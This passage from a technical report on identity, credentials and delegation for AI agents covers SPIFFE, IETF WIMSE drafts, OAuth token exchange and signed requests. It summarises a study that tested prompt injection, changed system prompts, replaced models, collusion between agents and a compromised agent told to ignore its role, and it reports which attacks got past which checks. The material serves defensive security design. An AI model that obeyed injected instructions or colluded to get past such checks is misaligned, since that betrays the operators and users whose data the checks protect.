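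The refund agent can keep some access after its certificate expires, because it may have used the certificate to obtain access tokens that expire separately. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes the same problem for agents on hosted platforms. After the platform stops vouching for a retired agent, the agent can keep its access for the remaining life of its last credential plus the life of any token it has already obtained. Carleton, who works at Anthropic and published this draft as an individual, notes that there is not yet a signal for notifying other companies' services that an agent has been permanently retired.

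### The IETF draft on agent identity

SPIRE issues certificates to any kind of workload, and the draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies the same approach to AI agents. Pieter Kasselman of Defakto Security, Jeff Lombardo of AWS, Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler and Brian Campbell of Ping Identity published the first version in March 2026. Nick Steele of OpenAI and Aaron Parecki of Okta had joined them by the July version.

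The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text. It is not yet a standard, and the group may still change it considerably.

AIMS, short for Agent Identity Management System, is a set of functions that a company needs, which may be spread over several products. They include naming agents, issuing and renewing their credentials, authenticating them, deciding what they may do and monitoring what they did. The draft explains how to combine existing protocols and defines no new ones. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by people who started the draft, argues that the existing standards are sufficient but still need to be put together. It says that new proposals for agent identity kept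 reinventing token formats and other parts that already worked.

The draft's main premise is that an agent is a workload and therefore needs the same things as any other networked program: a name, a key tied to that name and automatic renewal. A model's unpredictability matters a great deal when a service decides what the agent may do, but it doesn't change how the agent's program proves its name.

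Some members of the working group disagreed. IETF notes from the group's July 2026 meeting record several statements of support, an objection that the draft conflates definitions, and a request to separate agents from workloads. Another participant doubted that every agent is a workload and asked whether the term fits an agent that has only a client ID and a secret. Treating an agent as a workload suits the refund agent, which has its own container. It is less convincing when one process on a hosted platform serves many agents, because the operating system can then attest only to that process.

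In the draft, Kasselman and colleagues require every credential to have an expiry time, recommend that it be short-lived, and consider permanent API keys unsuitable for agents. They don't specify what evidence an authority must check before issuing a credential. The evidence could be a measurement from a security chip, a record of the software's build process, or the operator's word, and they suggest that riskier deployments may need several kinds.

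The rule that the language model must never have access to credentials covers the agent's own key and any other credential the agent uses for tools and services. In the simplest case, the program around the model only has to keep keys out of the text it sends to the model. Agents that can run shell commands need more care. If a command written by the model runs inside the refund agent's container, it has the agent's namespace and service account, so SPIRE's helper would give it the agent's certificate and key. An operator can prevent this by running such commands in a separate container with a different service account and no access to the helper's socket.

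### Naming a type, a running copy or a task

Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier. A company still has to decide what counts as one agent. The shop, for example, may run 50 copies of the refund agent at once, each working on a different ticket.

The simplest choice is to name the agent's type, as in `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund`. The payments tool then needs only one entry in its list of permitted callers, and a new copy can start work without any change to the rules. But all 50 copies have the same name. In SPIRE, copies on the same machine that match the same registration entry even receive the same stored certificate. If one copy misbehaves, the shop can't use the name to find it in the logs or to block only that copy.

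Giving each copy its own name, as in `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund/7f3d`, solves this but requires a separate registration entry for every copy. According to SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE*, a server's memory and processor use tends to grow in proportion to the number of entries. The payments tool also has to recognize new names, perhaps by accepting any whose path begins with `/agent/refund/`.

Carleton's draft gives each agent a permanent identifier that has no readable meaning and that the platform never reuses. Services may compare the identifier only as a whole. Everything else about the agent, such as its display name, groups and roles, is sent as separate properties, and services base their rules on those. An agent's log entries can therefore still be linked after it is renamed.

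Carleton also explains why agents so often share credentials. On a hosted platform, employees create agents for a particular chat channel or code repository, but they usually have no authority to set up credentials at the services those agents will use. So the company ends up with one credential for all its agents, and the services can't tell which agent did what. Under Carleton's proposal, an administrator approves the platform once for each service, and the service then accepts new agents the first time they appear.

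The shop could also include the task in each agent's ID, as in `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund/ticket-812`. The payments tool could then refuse refunds for any other ticket. But SPIRE would need a new entry for every ticket, and several agents might work on the same one. It makes more sense to put the ticket number in a signed token sent with the request.

The choice becomes harder when agents start other agents. The IETF notes describe a proposal called PEDIGREE, which addresses sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them. Their requests appear to the receiving service to come from the parent. One participant asked how sub-agents can share a credential that requires proof of a private key. Presumably they run where they can use the parent's key, in which case the service can't use the certificate to tell them apart.

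For the shop, the best compromise is probably to name the type and record the running copy and the ticket separately. This keeps the access rules short and still lets investigators trace a bad refund to one copy.

### Issuance speed for short-lived agents

Prakash (2026) argues in *AIP* that SPIFFE-style certificates take too long to issue for short-lived agents, but gives no measurements to support this.

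The argument is weak for an agent type that the shop has already registered. SPIRE's helper obtains the certificate before any process requests it, so a new copy of the refund agent needs only a local lookup. A fresh certificate requires little more than a round trip to the server, and the signature takes about a tenth of a millisecond on Cloudflare's figures. By comparison, one call to a language model usually takes seconds.

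Getting a certificate for a new name takes longer. With the default settings, a new registration entry can take about ten seconds to reach the helper, because the server can take up to five seconds to reload its entries and the helper can take up to five more to check for changes. A sub-agent that finishes its work in eight seconds might never receive a certificate in its own name. Starting an agent on a new machine takes even longer, because the machine has to pass attestation first, and the server allows only one attempt per second from each network address. Prakash's objection therefore applies mainly to companies that want a separate name for each copy or task.

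For such sub-agents, Prakash proposes using the public key as the name, so no authority has to issue anything. A key alone doesn't show who started the sub-agent, so the parent agent must sign a statement that passes on part of its authority. Prakash also objects, correctly, that SPIRE needs dedicated servers and helpers. A small company with three agents may reasonably decide running them isn't worthwhile.

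### Changes that leave the certificate valid

SPIRE's selectors mostly describe how a process started, but they can also cover some of what it contains. According to *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025), an administrator can register a hash of the container image (the packaged program and its files). A modified program would then not match the hash and would not receive a certificate.

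However, an agent's behavior depends on things that are often outside the image. The language model commonly runs on another company's machines, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) may be in a database, and the tools may run on other servers. Someone could edit the refund agent's system prompt so that it no longer tells the model to compare the order with the ticket. The container, service account and registration entry would stay the same, and SPIRE would keep renewing the certificate every 30 minutes.

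The shop could close part of this gap by storing the prompt inside the image and registering the image's hash. Every change to the prompt would then require a new registration, which might be a useful safeguard for an agent that handles money. The hash would not show whether the provider had changed the model.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure study

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a system that checks an agent's model, tools and prompt as well as its certificate, and measured how many attacks it stopped. All the checks run in ordinary code outside the language model.

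The system has five layers. The identity layer requires a signature on each request and derives the agent's name from its public key. The trust layer checks the agent's certificate, including its dates and whether the signing authority belongs to the agent's organization. The attestation layer compares the running model, the tool code and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions. The policy layer checks every database read and write the agent attempts. It refuses writes requested by another organization, transactions already processed, and reads of more than one record from a sensitive office. The accountability layer keeps a signed log without blocking any actions. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later edits are detectable.

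Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organizations resembling universities, each with agents for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside contacts. The attacks involved two of these organizations. They tested 14 attacks on five language models, running each of five wordings three times per model, for 75 trials per attack. They started with no defenses, then added the four blocking layers one at a time. A panel of five models judged by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped.

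The five agent models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so current models may refuse attacks at different rates.

| Attack | Stopped with no defense (%) | Stopped with four layers (%) | Layer aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20 | 100 | identity |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 100 | trust |
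| Compromised partner organization | 37 | 100 | trust |
| Expired certificate | 54 | 100 | trust |
| Certificate from another organization's authority | 75 | 100 | trust |
| Replaced model | 0 | 100 | attestation |
| Replaced tool | 79 | 100 | attestation |
| Changed system prompt | 27 | 100 | attestation |
| Repeated transaction | 15 | 75 | policy |
| Write requested by another organization | 15 | 71 | policy |
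| Bulk export by an insider | 96 | 81 | policy, in part |
| Compromised agent | 44 | 67 | none |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 52 | none |
| Collusion between agents | 31 | 32 | none (logged only) |

Averaged over all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% with no defense to 49% with the identity layer, 61% with trust, 76% with attestation and 84% with policy. These averages depend on the choice of attacks. Eight of the 14 are attacks that one of the first three layers detects directly, so a test with more prompt injection would have given a much lower final figure.

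Attestation made the largest single difference. In the replaced-model attack, someone secretly switched an agent's model to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which continued the work as normal. The attack succeeded in every trial before the researchers added attestation and in none afterward. Certificate checks had no effect because the agent's key and certificate hadn't changed. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the attestation check compared the running model with the approved one and refused any difference, but it confirms that neither a valid certificate nor the model's own caution can replace such a check.

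When no other defense is in place, whether a changed-prompt attack succeeds depends on the model. The models refused to follow the altered instructions in 27% of trials. Resistance to prompt injection ranged from 0% for two models to 93% for another, so a company that tested its defenses with only one model could badly misjudge them.

The stolen-certificate result shows only that the trust layer rejected certificates that no member organization's authority had signed. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the system can't detect a thief who has both an agent's private key and its genuine certificate. That thief would pass the identity and trust checks until someone revoked the certificate or it expired.

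### Attacks that remained

With all four blocking layers active, prompt injection through an instruction hidden in advising notes still succeeded in about half of the trials. The agent that read the notes had the right key, certificate, model, tools and system prompt, so it passed the first three layers' checks. Nguyen and Husain treat instructions hidden in data as a separate problem that the system doesn't address.

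Collusion was even harder to stop. A single request combined a student's financial data from one office with grades from another. Legitimate tasks sometimes need the same two records, so a rule against combining them would also block those tasks. Instead, the system logs such requests for later review. In the compromised-agent attack, someone told an office's agent to ignore its role and extract another office's financial data. The researchers suggest limiting which fields each office can return, but they didn't test this.

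The policy layer stopped only about three-quarters of the attacks it was meant for because some calls didn't match its rules. For example, the rule against repeated transactions looks for a transaction number in the database write, but some models left the number out. The apparent rise for compromised agents and fall for insiders are probably due to chance. No layer explains either change, and Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points in this table as noise.

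The checks hardly interfered with legitimate work. The agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without the system and 92% with it, over 90 trials each. All the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, including about 151 to verify signatures and certificates. That adds roughly 0.02% to a model call lasting one second. The researchers didn't measure performance under heavy load.

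### What the simulation did not test

All eight organizations ran in a single process on one computer, and that process both created and checked each signature, so the study didn't test whether the identity checks work when requests cross a real network. When one organization's agent passed a request to another organization, the system checked only whether the partner had been revoked. It didn't recheck the certificate or attest the agent that received the request, although it still checked every database call. The study also left out replacing keys, distributing revocations and hardware-based attestation.

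Some figures are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers ran only the trials with no defense and those with the deciding layer for three attacks (the expired certificate, the certificate from another organization's authority and the changed prompt), and inferred the other results. Excluding these three attacks, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80%. In some of the earlier runs, three of the five models returned empty replies, which the judges may have scored as real answers. Four of the five judges were also models under test, though the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

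The simulated certificates also left the expiry date outside the signed part, so someone able to edit a certificate could have extended its life. This didn't affect the results, and signing the date would fix it.

### Evidence from another company's machines

Nguyen and Husain also released a software package that works between separate companies, although their results don't come from it. In this version, the caller's own authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving company compares the report with the token. Because the caller's machine produces the report, someone who controls that machine can run a different prompt and report the approved one.

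SPIRE has a related limit because, as Segat notes, its attestation is local. The helper inspects only workloads on its own machine. If the shop accepts agents from its delivery partner, it has to trust the partner's entire trust domain and can't examine individual agents.

Remote attestation is meant to solve both problems. In the standard design that Segat describes, a machine produces evidence about its own state, often using a security chip. A separate verifier compares the evidence with known-good values, and the service that receives the request relies on the verifier's result. For an agent that uses a hosted model, evidence about the model would have to come from the model provider's machines.

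This work is at an early stage. Segat lists an experimental plugin that lets SPIRE issue identities only on machines that have passed such a check. Segat also lists two IETF drafts, neither yet adopted, that would connect hardware evidence to workload identities. At the July meeting, the WIMSE group discussed another proposal, to send the evidence in web request headers so that it could pass through proxies. One participant objected that the evidence has to be tied to the connection and pointed to a known vulnerability of this kind. Another thought combining platform evidence and keys was very complex.

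Companies would also have to agree on whose verifiers to trust. Each service now has to choose its verifiers in advance and store their keys. Segat found no working protocol that would let companies that don't trust one another choose verifiers together.

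## Passing an agent's identity and a user's authority through several services

When the payments tool checks a certificate, it identifies only the program at the other end of that connection. In a large company, a request often crosses several connections before it reaches the service that acts on it. For example, the shop may run a gateway in front of its internal services to spread requests over several servers, limit their rate and keep logs. The gateway has to decrypt a request to read it, so it completes the TLS handshake with the refund agent and opens a second connection to the payments tool.

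### What the payments tool sees behind a gateway

| Connection | Client certificate | Server certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent to gateway | `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund` | `spiffe://shop.example/gateway` |
| Gateway to payments tool | `spiffe://shop.example/gateway` | `spiffe://shop.example/payments` |

Both handshakes succeed, but the payments tool receives only the gateway's certificate, so it cannot distinguish between callers. Kasselman and colleagues warn that load balancers, service meshes and protocol translators break the chain of identity in the same way, and that serverless platforms can also hide it.

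The usual workaround is for the gateway to copy the caller's name into a header, a labeled line at the top of the web request:

`X-Client-Identity: spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund`

Any program can write such a header. Suppose the program that resizes product photos connects to the gateway with its own genuine certificate and includes this header. If the gateway passes the header on, the payments tool will treat the photo program as the refund agent. Adding a second, correct header doesn't reliably help, because the tool may read the first one. The gateway has to delete every incoming copy before it writes its own. RFC 9440, which defines the `Client-Cert` header for this purpose, requires gateways to do so.

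An attacker could also skip the gateway and send the forged header straight to the payments tool. The tool should therefore accept the header only on connections that use the gateway's client certificate. Even then, an intruder who controls the gateway can impersonate every agent behind it.

Some gateways can forward encrypted traffic without decrypting it, which keeps the original handshake intact but means they can't read requests. If the gateway decrypts the traffic, the agent needs to put proof of its identity in the request.

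### Certificate-bound tokens

Most methods for passing identity and authority between services build on OAuth 2.0, the common standard for giving a program limited access to a service. An authorization server issues an access token, which the program sends with each request. The token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of named fields signed by the server. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone who copies one from a log can use it until it expires.

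Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, also known as RFC 8705, turn it into a key-bound token, a credential that works only for a party that can prove possession of a particular private key. The refund agent requests the token over mutual TLS, and the authorization server adds a hash of the agent's certificate:

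`"cnf": { "x5t#S256": base64url(SHA-256(certificate)) }`

When the agent uses the token, the payments tool takes the client certificate from the TLS connection, hashes it and compares the result with this field. If the two differ, it must refuse the request. The authorization server signs the token, and the agent signs the TLS handshake. A thief who has only the token can't use it, and neither can a dishonest service that receives the token and tries it elsewhere.

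A thief who can also sign with the agent's private key can still use the token. The token also won't work with a renewed certificate, because the hash covers the whole certificate. If SPIRE replaces the refund agent's certificate every 30 minutes, the agent needs a new token just as often, even if the old one has hours left.

The gateway is a bigger limitation because the payments tool would hash the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's, find that it doesn't match the hash in the token, and refuse a legitimate refund. The gateway could compare the hashes itself or forward the agent's certificate in a header, but both options require the tool to trust the gateway again. The standard by Campbell and colleagues doesn't specify how to forward the certificate securely.

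### DPoP

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, or RFC 9449, move the proof from the connection into the request. The agent creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the access token to the public key. For every request, the agent then signs a new proof:

```
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.shop.example/refunds",
  "iat": 1796119200,
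  "jti": "(random identifier)",
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

The fields contain the request's method, its address, the time (10:00 UTC on December 1, 2026), a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The public key is in the proof's header. The payments tool verifies the signature with that key and confirms that the token is tied to it. It also checks that the method, address and token hash match the request and that the proof is recent. A gateway can pass the proof and token on unchanged, but if it rewrites the address, the tool has to know the one the agent used.

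The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the refund's details. A compromised gateway could change the amount from $150 to $200, or replace order 4417 with another order, without invalidating the proof. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep DPoP simple and relied on TLS to protect it, but TLS stops protecting the body wherever a gateway decrypts the request.

Someone who captures a token and its proof can also replay them at the same address while the proof is still recent. As with early data in TLS, the tool can prevent this by storing each proof's identifier until the proof expires, but only if all its instances share the stored identifiers.

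An intruder with brief access to the agent's key can also sign proofs dated in the future and use them later from another machine. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer to get around the bank's audit controls. A server can block this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from the server. Even without such values, the prepared proofs stop working when the access token expires, because each one contains that token's hash.

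### WIMSE proof tokens

DPoP proves that the caller holds a key, but it doesn't authenticate the caller. The IETF's WIMSE group starts with identity instead, defining a Workload Identity Token that is in effect a certificate in token form. The token must never be used as a bearer token, so the caller must also prove with each request that it holds the corresponding key.

*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies one kind of proof. The agent signs the intended address, an expiry time seconds or minutes away, a unique identifier and a hash of its identity token. If the request contains other tokens about the user or the user's authority, the agent must also sign their hashes. A compromised gateway therefore can't replace Dana's token with her manager's. The payments tool checks each hash and must not base access decisions on any additional token whose hash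 is missing from the proof.

The tool must also compare the address in the proof with a list in its own settings. If it used the request's `Host` or `X-Forwarded-Host` header instead, an attacker could reuse a proof meant for another service by writing that service's name in the header.

The August 2026 version puts the proof in the standard `Authorization` header, though the July draft by Kasselman and colleagues still describes a separate header. A request therefore can't also carry a bearer token in the `Authorization` header. Campbell and Schwenkschuster intend this, because a request that relied on both would be only as secure as the weaker of the two.

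Like DPoP, this proof doesn't protect the request body. It also doesn't cover the request's method. Campbell and Schwenkschuster say it provides no protection from an actively malicious intermediary. They also forbid logging proofs by default, since someone could replay a logged proof before it expires.

### Signed HTTP messages

The other WIMSE method does cover the body. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, have the agent sign the main parts of the request. For the refund, the signed text would look roughly like this:

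```
"@method": POST
"@path": /refunds
"@query": ?
"workload-identity-token": (the agent's identity token)
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": (list of signed parts, start and expiry times,
    random number, tag, intended recipient)
```

The payments tool first validates the identity token and gets the public key from it. It then verifies the signature, the times and the recipient, and compares its own hash of the body with the signed one. A gateway that changed $150 to $200 could calculate a new hash but couldn't sign it.

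The signature uses a separate recipient field instead of the host name because gateways often rewrite the host name. A gateway that rewrites the path or body, even for legitimate reasons, will still break the signature.

An exact copy of the request may still work. Salowey and Sheffer recommend that receivers reject random numbers they have already seen, but they don't require several servers to share a record of those numbers. So the payments tool still needs to ensure that it pays each refund only once, whichever method the shop chooses.

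The agent can also demand a signed response, which contains the random number from its request so that nobody can pass off an old response as a new one. If the agent doesn't demand a signature, a gateway can remove the signature from a response without the agent noticing.

| Method | What the agent signs for the request | Still works if a gateway decrypts the request | What an attacker can still do |
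|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | nothing | yes | use a stolen token anywhere that accepts it |
| Certificate-bound token | the TLS handshake | only if the gateway checks or forwards the certificate | impersonate agents from a compromised gateway that the tool trusts |
| DPoP | method, address, time, token hash | yes | change the body; replay a recent proof at the same address |
| WIMSE proof token | recipient, expiry, hashes of all tokens | yes | change the method or body; replay a recent proof |
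| Signed HTTP message | method, path, query, identity token, body hash, recipient | yes, if the gateway leaves these parts unchanged | replay an exact copy to a server that hasn't seen it |

None of these methods stops a thief who has both the agent's token and its private key, or an intruder who can make the agent's program sign requests.

According to IETF's *WIMSE Workload to Workload* (2025), the design team expected to choose between proof tokens and signed messages. More than a year later, the group was still developing both as separate drafts. Signed messages suit the refund agent better because the amount and order number are in the message body.

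### Acting for Dana

A signed request proves that the refund agent sent it, but not that the agent is working for Dana. The agent could send Dana's access token, but that would identify only Dana to the payments tool. Kasselman and colleagues also advise against having tools forward the tokens they receive, since every service that handles a token is another place where someone could steal it.

Delegation, in which a user or program gives an agent part of its own authority, needs a token that identifies both parties. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published as RFC 8693, provides one. Suppose Dana has signed in to the support app, and the app calls the refund agent with a token issued for that purpose. The agent sends this token to the authorization server and asks for a new one:

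```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token = (the token that represents Dana)
actor_token   = (the refund agent's own token)
audience      = https://payments.shop.example
scope         = orders:read refunds:create
```

The server verifies both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana and whether Dana has the permissions it asks for. If so, it issues a token with these main fields:

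```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund" },
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(hash of the agent's public key)" }
}
```

Dana is the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using, and the agent is the actor, the program making the request. Only the payments tool should accept the token, which expires at 10:05. The last field ties the token to the agent's key.

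To check order 4417, the payments tool has to call the order database. It exchanges the token again and asks for less:

| Call | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support app to refund agent | Dana | none listed | none | `tickets:read orders:read refunds:create` |
| Refund agent to payments tool | Dana | refund agent | none | `orders:read refunds:create` |
| Payments tool to order database | Dana | payments tool | refund agent | `orders:read` |

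An intruder who steals the last token and manages to use it can read orders but not issue refunds. This narrowing of access depends on what each program requests and on the authorization server's rules.

The server records earlier actors by nesting one `act` field inside another. Under RFC 8693, services can base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, but earlier actors are informational only. The order database can log that the refund agent started the request, but it shouldn't use this to decide whether to allow access.

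Kasselman and colleagues describe a simpler format, which identifies the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`. Dana signs in on the authorization server's own page, so the agent never handles Dana's password. Once Dana approves the access, the server sends the agent a code. The agent then authenticates with its own credential and exchanges the code for a token.

The draft also distinguishes this approval from a pop-up in which an agent's program asks the user to confirm an action. Under the draft, the pop-up alone doesn't count as authorization, because the program could display the wrong details or ignore the answer. Instead, the authorization server can send a request to Dana's phone and issue the token only if she agrees.

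### Transaction tokens

The scope `refunds:create` doesn't limit the refund agent's token to order 4417 or $150. Until 10:05, the token would allow refunds on any order that the payments tool's own rules accept.

The payments tool may consist of several small services, such as a fraud check, a ledger and a connection to the bank. If they pass the access token among themselves, it could end up in a log file or a crash report. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds such a token and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount.

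A transaction token limits this risk. When the request arrives, the payments tool exchanges the access token for a short-lived token that covers only this transaction. The issuer adds a unique transaction number, the user's identity, details of the caller and the facts of the transaction, here order 4417 and $150. The ledger can then refuse any instruction that doesn't match the token. Services outside the payments tool won't accept it as an access token.

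A thief could still repeat the same transaction before the token expires, so the ledger should process each transaction number only once. The token also can't correct a mistake in the original request. If the agent asks for a refund on the wrong order, every service will receive a valid token for that order.

Services can use transaction tokens and WIMSE proofs together. The agent's identity can determine which operations the agent may call, and the transaction token determines which order it may affect.

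### Delegation in Kagenti

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a working demonstration that combines mutual TLS with token exchange. The demonstration uses Kagenti, an open-source project for running agents on Kubernetes, and is not a supported product.

In the example, a user named Alice asks an agent called `summarizer-tech` to summarize a document. The process has five main steps:

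1. Alice signs in through Keycloak, an identity server, and receives a token.
2. Her request goes to a service that runs the agents. A proxy beside this service intercepts it.
3. The proxy exchanges Alice's token at Keycloak for one that identifies both Alice and the agent.
4. The agent service calls the document service over mutual TLS and sends the new token.
5. The document service verifies Keycloak's signature and asks a separate policy service whether this user and this agent may read the document.

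The certificates identify the services, while the token identifies the user and the agent. SPIRE registers long-running software, whereas people sign in and out, so Red Hat didn't give users certificates. The proxy handles the exchange, so developers don't have to write authentication code for each agent.

The token's fields are the reverse of those in the Dana example, with the agent as `sub` and Alice inside `act`. Under RFC 8693, this would mean Alice is acting for the agent. The demonstration works because its services all interpret the fields the same way, but a service that followed the standard could apply Alice's permissions to the agent or the agent's permissions to Alice. Companies that combine software from several suppliers should check how each product interprets these fields before relying on either one.

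The certificate in step 4 also belongs to the shared agent service, not to `summarizer-tech`. Red Hat notes that a compromised service can't forge a token, but it could reuse any token it had already received until that token expired. Kagenti can give an agent its own SPIFFE identity where the deployment allows it, which would reduce this risk.

The demonstration also doesn't yet cover services that can't read its tokens. Amazon's file storage, GitHub and Slack each have their own way of authenticating callers, and Red Hat calls translating between them the "last mile" problem. If the shop's bank accepts only an API key, the record of Dana and the agent ends at the payments tool.

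### Trust between organizations

Every service inside the shop can trust the same certificate authority and authorization server, but the delivery partner has its own. Suppose the refund agent also needs to cancel the partner's delivery of order 4417.

First, the two companies need to recognize each other's certificates. In SPIFFE, each publishes the public keys of its certificate authorities, and the other downloads them regularly because they change. The partner can then verify `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund` in an ordinary mutual TLS handshake. The partner still has to decide which of the shop's workloads may call its services, and the handshake contains nothing about Dana.

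Passing on Dana's authority takes a second arrangement, called identity chaining. Kasselman and colleagues recommend it when different authorization servers protect the services involved:

1. The refund agent gives its current token to the shop's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the partner's server.
2. The shop's server signs a grant that identifies Dana.
3. The agent presents the grant to the partner's authorization server.
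4. The partner's server verifies the signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token for the delivery service.

The partner still controls access to its service because it can refuse the grant or issue a narrower token than the agent requested. However, it must already trust the shop's authorization server, and a dishonest operator or an attacker who compromised that server could forge any employee's approval. A related method suits companies whose authorization servers all trust the same sign-in provider and saves users from signing in again.

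The draft also tells companies to share only the information the other side needs. The delivery service may need to know that an authorized support employee approved the cancellation, but probably doesn't need Dana's email address.

### The case for agent-specific protocols

Setting up trust between each pair of companies takes work, and some researchers argue that agents will need to cooperate with strangers too often for this setup to be practical. They also object that workload identity describes too little of what an agent is.

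The Agent Identity Protocol by Prakash mainly addresses the first problem. It centers on a token whose permissions an agent can narrow without contacting a server. The shop signs a first block that lists permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of further delegations. If the refund agent starts a sub-agent to look up orders, it adds a signed block that allows only that task. The receiving service verifies every signature and checks that no block grants more than the one before it.

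An agent can't narrow an ordinary JWT itself, because changing any field invalidates the server's signature. With token exchange, only the authorization server can issue the narrower token, so each delegation requires another call to it. RFC 8693 token exchange can record the delegation chain in nested `act` fields, although Prakash claims that it keeps no record. The authorization server writes and vouches for those fields, whereas in Prakash's design each agent signs its own step.

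The protocol adds little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2,750. Prakash ran all the tests on one computer, so they don't show how the system would perform between companies.

The security results are less informative. Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six attacks. The other two, exceeding the delegation limit and leaving the reason for a delegation blank, break rules that Prakash's protocol defines but ordinary JWTs lack. Prakash leaves a comparison with a real OAuth system to future work.

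The protocol does not itself prevent someone who captures a token from replaying it until it expires, so another layer, such as TLS, has to do so. It also doesn't keep a running total of the amount spent with each token, so a token with a $150 limit wouldn't by itself stop an agent from making ten refunds of $150.

In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) focus on the second problem. They argue that a SPIFFE certificate identifies only a running workload, while a stranger also needs to know who wrote the agent, what code it runs, who operates it and where. Their proposed identity card lists all four, along with the limits of what the agent may ever do. A shared registry checks the details and signs the card, so an intruder who took over the shop's servers could not pass off altered code as the original developer's.

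An agent can issue a card to a sub-agent, but only with equal or fewer permissions, and revoking the first card also cancels the second. When two agents interact, the session's permissions are

`S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_A ∩ S_B)`

where `S_A` and `S_B` are the most that each agent may do and `S_policy` is what the receiving agent's rules allow. This prevents an agent from borrowing permissions it lacks. It could also block useful work, because the refund agent would need permission to move money itself before it could ask a payments agent to do so.

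InterSAGE is a design with no performance tests or deployment. The registry checks the code's hash when it issues a card, but the model or a separately stored system prompt could change unnoticed, as with SPIRE's image hashes. Zou and colleagues also assume that nobody compromises the registry's main key.

The proposed exchange between agents is weaker than a TLS handshake. Each agent signs a random number it chose itself, not one chosen by the other agent, so an attacker could reuse a recorded signature unless the receiver keeps a record of the numbers it has seen. The agents then compute a shared secret from those numbers and signatures, so an eavesdropper could compute it too if the exchange weren't protected by TLS or similar encryption.

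### The case for existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues instead combine existing standards. They warn that agent protocols developed in isolation may not work together. A service that already accepts OAuth tokens can distinguish Dana from the refund agent by reading two more fields. To accept InterSAGE's cards, it would need new software and a registry that its partners also trust.

Prakash criticizes an early version of the draft for leaving its authorization section unfinished. The July version covers user approval, transaction tokens and access between organizations. It also acknowledges that the existing protocol for asking a user's approval on another device doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task.

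The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Prakash considers OAuth the simpler and more mature choice when one client calls one server, and SPIFFE stronger for long-running workloads within one company's systems. Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as an addition to existing protocols and accept that each of its parts has a precedent in earlier work. Adoption may be a bigger problem than design. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security firm Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers.

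Existing standards seem sufficient for the shop's own refunds. A signed request identifies the agent, token exchange identifies Dana, and a transaction token prevents changes to the order and amount. Prakash's approach becomes more attractive when agents from several companies delegate work to one another and no authorization server serves them all. The receiving company still has to decide whose first signature to trust.

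## How attribute-based access control decides a request

By this point, the payments tool has good evidence that the refund agent sent the request, that the agent is working for Dana, and that nobody changed the order number or the amount on the way. It still has to decide whether to pay, and it uses ABAC to do that.

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as SP 800-162, gives the standard definition of ABAC. ABAC grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object based on attributes of the subject and object, conditions in the environment, and policies that refer to these. An attribute is a name with a value, such as `assignee = Dana`. A subject can be a person or a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service, so the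 definition covers agents.

A policy is therefore a Boolean function, which takes attributes as input and returns true or false. For refunds, it might be:

```
allow(s, a, r, e) =
        s.name = spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund
    AND a = refund
    AND e.ticket.order = r
    AND e.ticket.assignee = e.user
    AND e.amount ≤ 200
```

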